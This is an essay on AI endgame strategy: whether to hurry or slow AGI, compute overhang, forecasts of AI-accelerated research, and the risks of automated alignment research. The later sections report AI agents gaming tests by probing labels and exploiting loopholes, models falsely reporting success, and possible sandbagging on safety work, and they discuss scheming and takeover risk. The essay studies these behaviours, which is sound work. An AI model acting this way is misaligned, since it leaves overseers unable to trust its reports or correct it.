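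The comparison with sleep only works if hurrying leaves the endgame itself unchanged. Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, complained in the comments that almost nobody seriously believes the version of the argument for hurrying that Byrnes attacked. Sotala's reason for hurrying was to "buy ourselves a longer time period" for effective alignment research by doing capability research today, which is quite different from losing some years. Byrnes added a fuller statement of this view to his post. He had already told Sotala that more capability research now might be good on balance if it makes the development of AGI more gradual, but that otherwise the researchers might as well be asleep.

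Another commenter there asked whether people would rather have ten years to work on the problem, and see the kind of AI that will become AGI only in the last two, or have six years and see it throughout. If a year of research with the right kind of AI is worth *w* years without it, the longer schedule is worth 8 + 2*w* and the shorter one 6*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 2, and the shorter schedule is better when *w* is higher. Most people who favour late work would accept a *w* of 2, and Ord's estimates suggest that some would accept 10.

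But the example assumes what Byrnes disputes, that hurrying lengthens the late period, here from two years to six. If that period lasts two years on both schedules, the slower schedule is worth 8 + 2*w* and the hurried one 4 + 2*w*, so hurrying loses four years of research whatever the value of *w*.

### Compute overhang

The main reason to think that an earlier endgame would be longer is that there would be less compute overhang, which is unused computing power that would let AI progress jump once somebody finds a missing method. One of Sotala's commenters imagines that somebody had invented AGI in 1999 or 2009, and that it had needed a special supercomputer when the world had only one or two. The system could not have copied itself widely, and people would probably have had years to study it. If somebody invents AGI when there are millions of suitable chips, its owner could run a great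 many copies at once, or immediately train a much larger version.

So if the method is coming anyway, it may be safer for it to come while computing power is scarce. Shah has argued against slowing AI down partly for this reason, since chips and methods would both become more efficient during the delay, making it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that the overhang could grow suddenly if chip technology improved or much more money became available. Regulation might also increase it. If a government banned large training runs while chipmakers kept producing chips, the unused stock would grow for as long as the ban lasted. According to the essay, time during takeoff is also more valuable than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some time before takeoff to get more during it.

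Byrnes calls this line of argument fragile because it requires people to guess which obstacles to AGI will be overcome first. Sotala, for example, lists better neuroscience among the things that would speed up a later endgame. But if AGI depends on understanding the brain, more neuroscience today might equally start the endgame sooner. Byrnes also thinks the world already has more than enough computing power for superhuman AI and lacks only the method. If so, the overhang already exists and hurrying cannot prevent it. He expects small effects at most. For instance, a shortage of good software for programming chips might add a few months to the work today, but only a few weeks in ten years.

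The strength of the argument for hurrying also depends on how much more investors could spend at the time. Developers can increase the computing power behind AI slowly, by building better chips, or sometimes quickly, by spending more on existing ones. If AGI arrives while investors could still multiply their spending, the overhang is large even though the date is early. The overhang would be smallest after spending had levelled off, so the argument does not favour earlier dates in general.

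People can leave abilities unused as well as chips. Paul Christiano has defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that people prefer. He argued that if safety researchers avoided the method, the world would underestimate AI for longer and progress would later be faster. The AI company Conjecture rejects this argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argues that because progress is exponential, a slight gain today leads to much larger gains later, which bring the deadline significantly closer. It adds that if every alignment researcher justified a small acceleration in this way, the accelerations would add up.

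The second point seems better than the first. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10% today. AI will then reach any dangerous level about seven weeks sooner, whether that level was two years away or twenty. The discovery brings that date forward by much more only if it also raises the rate of growth, for example by attracting investors. Some discoveries do, which is a reason to be careful with them.

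### Hurrying now and slowing down later

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an argument against going faster that holds even if alignment research depends on better AI. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study or use each generation of AI systems before a more dangerous one arrives. By the time AI reaches any given level, they have therefore done less safety research than they would have at the slower speed. Competition also gives companies a reason to assign more of their staff and AI systems to capabilities work.

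This argument is convincing for a race at a constant speed, but Sotala and the other defenders of an early endgame want to move fast through the early generations and slowly through the last ones. Suppose there are four generations that would each normally be the newest for a year, and that a year of safety research is worth 1 unit with the first, 2 with the second, 4 with the third and 8 with the fourth.

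At normal speed the total is 15 units, and at double speed throughout it is 7.5. If developers go through the first three generations at double speed and spend the year and a half they save on the fourth, they get 3.5 + 2.5 × 8 = 23.5 units. But if they then cannot slow down, they get only 7.5. Hurrying therefore gives a higher expected total than normal speed only if the chance that they will slow down is above about 47%. Diminishing returns would raise that figure, because all the extra time goes to one generation.

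Whether to hurry thus depends heavily on whether anybody can slow down near the end. Slowing down is already hard, and Byrnes expects it to be harder in the endgame, when many powerful governments and companies will think they could win a sprint. If he is right, researchers would never get to use the time saved by hurrying.

### Would a later endgame have more careless developers?

Another reason for hurrying is that the companies now in front may be more careful than those that would join them later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes this as at least plausible. It adds that AI currently needs so much computing power that everybody can see who is developing it, though this visibility may not last.

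A commenter on Byrnes's post made a rough calculation in early 2023, when three companies had the most powerful models and one, Anthropic, focused on safety. If AI systems had started to do most research then, perhaps a third of their work would have gone into safety. If this had happened two years later, two more large companies and three startups might have caught up without caring much about safety, and the share would have fallen to an eighth.

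The calculation treats all companies as equally large, and assumes that Anthropic would devote everything to safety and the others nothing. The share devoted to safety also depends on decisions that a company can reverse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. The commenter acknowledged that the argument fails unless AI systems can do useful alignment research before AGI arrives, and worried that companies would automate the easy parts of that research and leave out the central ones. The number of careless developers is a real drawback of delay, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the benefit of several more years of preparation.

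### Is it now or never?

Some people want to go ahead for reasons that have little to do with safety research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and observes that they will all die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence. In his models, the benefits often justify accepting even a high chance of catastrophe. But under many parameter settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

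The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares such haste to a taxi driver offering to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing you and your family. Any sane passenger would decline. Bostrom could fairly reply that a delay to transformative AI would last longer than five minutes, and that some people would die during it.

About 60 million people die each year, or around 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay is then worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. That threshold is easy to meet if Amodei is right that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. It would be hard to meet once safety research had stopped making progress, so this rough calculation doesn't justify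 waiting forever.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the choice is between rushing to build smarter-than-human AI, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to do it properly, rather than between now and never. Both say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds, and Yudkowsky once spent several years trying to build them as quickly as possible.

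In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (LessWrong, 30 November 2026), wolajacy argues that this time might not be available. wolajacy attributes AI progress to steadily cheaper chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably scare investors away, and restarting would be hard. wolajacy also thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and concludes that now may be the best chance to go ahead.

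Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it bizarre to worry that a stop to AI would be permanent. She compares this to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks there is little risk that a stop would last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about AI if it is so valuable. She also suspects that those who fear a permanent stop trust the present generation far more than later ones, and want the present generation to make the decision.

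Grace seems to be right that a halt would not be permanent, even on wolajacy's own account of progress. If investors left but the cost of computing kept halving every two years, a training run that was too expensive today would cost about a thirtieth as much in ten years, and somebody would surely try again. But the argument about compute overhang then replaces wolajacy's, because by then many more developers could afford the attempt, and it would be harder to know who they were.

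## Has the last stage begun, and could anyone tell?

A plan for the endgame can only help if somebody notices that the endgame has begun. Stein-Perlman hopes this will get easier, because companies near the end should see more clearly who is ahead and how large the danger is. Yudkowsky is much less hopeful in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He expects signs, but thinks people will always be able to dispute them.

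Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. He argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thinks AI has no equivalent, and that experts cannot provide one, because even people close to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Enrico Fermi, for example, was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, three years before he did it.

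### What the companies believe

Shlegeris's endgame begins when companies believe they are building models that will very soon be transformative and might try to take over. By that standard it has probably begun at Anthropic and OpenAI, slightly before the 2027 date he used for planning. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting this threshold requires AI capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation to be a plausible cause.

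*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. As for takeover, Amodei already fears what a swarm of agents could do within a year. The Hugging Face attack has also given researchers alarming behaviour to study in real models, which Shlegeris expected to happen in the endgame.

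The drawback of this standard is that outsiders know only what a company tells them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where its best estimate was slightly under two but it called a higher figure plausible. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

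Cotra's "crunch time" is a stricter test, and nobody claims that any company has met it. How close crunch time is depends largely on how much AI is already speeding up AI research.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research is about the most direct way to tell whether a takeoff is approaching. METR tried to do this from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

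The published case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how quickly this number rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
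| The same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure from all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

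METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The public cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

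The visible data also fit a milder account. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it matched a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump from building a larger model would not reinforce itself, whereas an acceleration from automated research might. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models alone could show a single jump and no other change. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, but they do not rule out the jump followed by faster progress that dprkay describes.

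The index also has no natural unit. Ten points near the top may represent more or less real ability than ten points near the bottom, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how Epoch AI and Anthropic built the scale. The choice of measure also mattered when Epoch AI studied an earlier acceleration, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Progress sped up on three of its four measures but stayed linear on the fourth. That measure gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions.

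### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the pace of researchers' work. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods, and only the improvement in methods has sped up. If better methods used to account for a fraction *s* of progress, they must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total while computing power grows at its old rate. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half, and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

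Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress on methods is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra experiments, doubling that progress then takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. She raises the estimate to about 10 times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

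The answer depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range would fall from 4–9 to 2.7–4.8. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people are bad at judging this. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was making them 19% slower. METR could not complete a follow-up, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

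Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A large speed-up seems likely, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it is nearer 3 times or 10.

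### Pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then measure how well it predicts text it has never seen. If it typically gives the right next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better prediction lowers both perplexity and its logarithm, which is called the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the other methods developers use mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining.

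Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen data from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and 14% a year after it.

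This matters for the endgame because AI systems that found better training methods would probably lower the loss. Developers also cannot improve the figure simply by preparing a model for well-known tests. But the ratio is so high partly because the loss hardly moved before, so it does not show that AI is now progressing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly during those years through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149.

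The sudden fall also has a plain explanation. gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used the computing power it had built up. gw doesn't insist that this is right, but thinks any other explanation must be more convincing. That seems reasonable. If the explanation is right, much of the fall will not recur.

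Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI says it used little test data. To explain why broader capability indices show no matching break, METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

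So the loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining is improving quickly again, but weak evidence about the cause. The decision to publish them does support Stein-Perlman. Pachocki accepted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Anthropic replied with its own loss curve twelve days later, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company might therefore know exactly how far ahead of its competitors it was without knowing how close its models were to having dangerous abilities.

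### The forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a Superhuman AI Researcher as, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

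They took METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their own most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They then projected the trend in several ways. Extending the recent pace gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by about July or September 2027, extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. These estimates agree fairly well, but they rely mostly on data from Anthropic, so an error in its figures could shift several of them together.

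The group's record also gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. To their credit, they publish these checks and say when events surprise them.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a forecast as a private citizen in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, meaning AI so much better than humans at almost everything that humans would have very little chance of controlling it. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

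Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also finds it odd that METR's report surprised so many people, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. The surprise fits Yudkowsky's account quite well, because many people had already seen the evidence but changed their minds only when a respected outsider reported it.

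### What the sceptics think the measures miss

Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects rapid progress, with AI able by next year to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He evidently thinks AI could do all this and still be many years from replacing people.

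| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | AI that can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About 33% |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
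| Kokotajlo | 27 November | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | 27 November | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |

Critics often complain that the measures cover the kind of work AI does best. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it may not apply to more complicated work. It is much harder to score how well AI chooses which problem to study or notices that an experiment tested the wrong thing. If such work becomes the bottleneck, research could speed up for a while and then stall. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

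Other sceptics judge from their own jobs. One reader, who used AI at work every day, told Patel he was seeing nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) takes the complaint seriously. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack some basic abilities to learn, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030. He also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

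These are fair challenges to the claim that AI will soon automate the whole economy. They apply less to research inside the AI companies, where staff use stronger unreleased models and far more computing power than customers do. Much of that research is also writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which suits current models unusually well. AI could therefore transform AI research while an accountant sees little change, and the endgame would begin before most people had reason from their own experience to believe in it.

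### Starting too early and too late

Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 deadline allows, and also bad if it fails whenever the crucial events come later. The two mistakes have different consequences. Christiano fears that slowing down will be very dangerous once an intelligence explosion is under way, because the companies' security is too weak. If a company held back a dangerous system, somebody might steal it or the methods for building it. He also doubts that the companies' risk assessment procedures are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

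Starting too early wastes resources that are hard to recover. A company that stopped in 2026 for a danger that came in 2032 might have lost its lead by then. Researchers who had dropped long projects for emergency work would have lost years of serial research. People might also be slower to believe the next warning. One worry in the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo was that if developers paused now, the public still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

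Suppose the chance that the endgame has begun, or is about to, is *p*. An emergency measure is then worth starting if being late would be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as being early. That ratio is 4 at Erdil's 20%, 2 at Christiano's one in three, and 1 at Kokotajlo's even odds. The comparison is rough because their forecasts cover different events and periods, but it suggests that Erdil and Kokotajlo should disagree only about measures for which being late is between one and four times as bad as being early. For better security, being late is probably much more than four times as bad, since a company that improves its security too soon loses little. For ending all long-term research, being late may be less bad than being early.

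A company can also wait a month and reassess, which is sensible if the next month will bring much better evidence. But waiting gets riskier as progress speeds up. METR's investigation took eleven weeks, and if its main conclusion is right, Anthropic's models improved as much in that time as they used to in five months.

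## Can AI systems do the safety work when the time comes?

Most plans for the endgame rely on automated alignment research, which AI systems mostly do themselves. A developer first builds a model just capable enough to do this research and hopefully too weak to be dangerous. People check the model for hidden aims and check the research it produces. They then use this research to align a somewhat more capable successor, which helps to align the next model, and so on. People do less of the research with each generation, until AI does most of it.

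The plan is attractive because people only have to align the first model, rather than work out for themselves how to align a superintelligence. Each model then aligns a slightly more capable successor. AI systems might also do in weeks the thinking that would take people years, which matters because some alignment research has to be done in sequence.

But mistakes can accumulate when each generation of AI aligns the next. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning its successor properly, the chance of getting through ten generations without a mistake is about 60%. A later generation might notice an earlier mistake, but nobody could count on that if the mistake had produced a misaligned model that was now doing the research.

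### From Superalignment to the plans of 2026

Jan Leike proposed a version of this plan in 2022, when he worked at OpenAI. In July 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, started a team called Superalignment to carry it out. They wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and their first step was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

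Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after it began. According to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*, Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power, so the team's end is weak evidence about whether the plan can work. It better illustrates what can happen to such a promise when the same chips could be used for products. The team's four-year deadline would have fallen in July 2027, about when Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the timing looks roughly right.

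The plan remained in use after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, which now argues that as AI begins to build itself, safety research can keep pace only if AI does more and more of that research too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects his company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on AI to help with safety research if AI takes over the rest of AI research.

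AI companies already leave a lot of work to their models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code by September. More tellingly, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive people, writes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by late September, up from under 1% in February. Both figures cover AI work in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

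### What AI researchers have achieved so far

AI systems were already doing some of the testing in 2025. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released that October, puts a model through simulated situations that might bring out bad behaviour. In two experiments in 2026, AI agents also came up with the ideas and decided which to pursue.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which are often wrong. The Superalignment team introduced this problem in 2023. The weak model stands in for people, who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A good method gets the strong model to do nearly as well as it would have with correct labels.

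The measure of success was the share of the performance gap between the weak and strong models that a method recovered. For example, if the weak model scores 60% on a test and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week, and could invent new methods. The agents could also check their scores on the test without limit. Still, they cost $22 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra hours.

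The results were weaker outside the original problem. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It raised the score by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they didn't get enough useful information out of the larger model, and that a better attempt might succeed.

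The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They worked out the correct labels for some test examples by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. On the coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were supposed to learn from the weak model. When the researchers closed these loopholes, the agents found new ones.

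In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner took on a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a way to train a small model, train it for about half an hour, and receive a combined score on three to five safety tests.

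The scoring made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53%, but a score of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at other tasks, and kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

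On that hidden test, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point. Starting the agents from a human idea gave no advantage.

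Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck must have helped. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only through random error, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The hidden test is better evidence, because the agents could not optimize for it.

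Both experiments used a numerical score to judge whether an idea worked. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of alignment research will increasingly be designing tests that agents can work towards without exploiting them. AI's success in mathematics has also come on problems with a clear test. Hobbhahn mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, with a proof that a machine verified. No machine can verify in this way that a new model is safe to use, and the plan depends on somebody judging this correctly.

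### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the plan could end in catastrophe even if no AI system tries to undermine it. They worry that the research will look convincing but be wrong. They leave aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, since people would at least know that they had failed. They also leave aside sabotage, although it is a real concern. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

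In each round, a company has to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing an aim of its own, before deciding whether to put it to work. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment, and it could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The estimated risk has to be low, and the estimates have to be calibrated, so that if a company estimates a 1% risk for each of a hundred models, about one of them is scheming. Individual research papers are useful only as far as they improve this estimate, and people could combine a hundred sound papers into a bad estimate.

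Researchers cannot directly measure the risk a model poses, because they would have to put it somewhere it could do catastrophic harm and see what it did. They use proxies instead, such as the model's honesty in tests, signals from inside the network, or experiments on weaker models deliberately made deceptive. Someone must then judge how much each result reveals about the real model. Capability researchers seldom have this problem, because they can run a new model on a benchmark and see whether it does better than the last one. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research.

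Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements fuzzy, because there are no clear criteria for a correct answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot define exactly what a bus looks like. On other tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed this view. Physicists could keep testing for decades until they corrected their mistake, but a company that wrongly decides its model is safe may not get another chance.

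People make such mistakes too, so the argument against automation depends largely on whether AI mistakes are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why they might be. One is Sotala's problem that training which rewards answers for looking good removes the mistakes human judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also write more than anyone has time to read carefully, and a method for aligning superintelligence might rely on arguments that no human can follow.

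Models in the spring of 2026 often failed in cruder ways. When researchers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures are easy to recognise when the researchers know that a task is impossible, but would be harder to recognise in research whose answer nobody knows.

### When the evidence shares a mistake

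Copies of the same model are also likely to share mistakes, because they have the same weights and training data. This could make an overall assessment wrong even if every paper in it was careful. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose the company starts with even odds that the next model is scheming. Each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe, and a 30% chance if it is scheming. All ten papers turn out to be reassuring. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if so, the papers are as likely to be reassuring about a scheming model as about a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11.

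| Chance that the shared theory is wrong | Chance of scheming after 5 reassuring papers | After 10 papers | After 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.002% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

In this example, more papers of the same kind hardly help after the first few. This weakens one of the main advantages of AI labour, its abundance. The company would do better to pay for a single study that doesn't rely on the theory, but it can only do that if somebody notices that the other papers rely on it. Human researchers also share assumptions, so the problem predates AI, but AI makes it worse.

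### Can people learn to trust the work?

Bowkis and colleagues want developers to train agents that make these difficult judgements reliably, and see two ways to do it. One is to train an agent on a related task that is easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. There is also no direct way to check how well it does the harder task.

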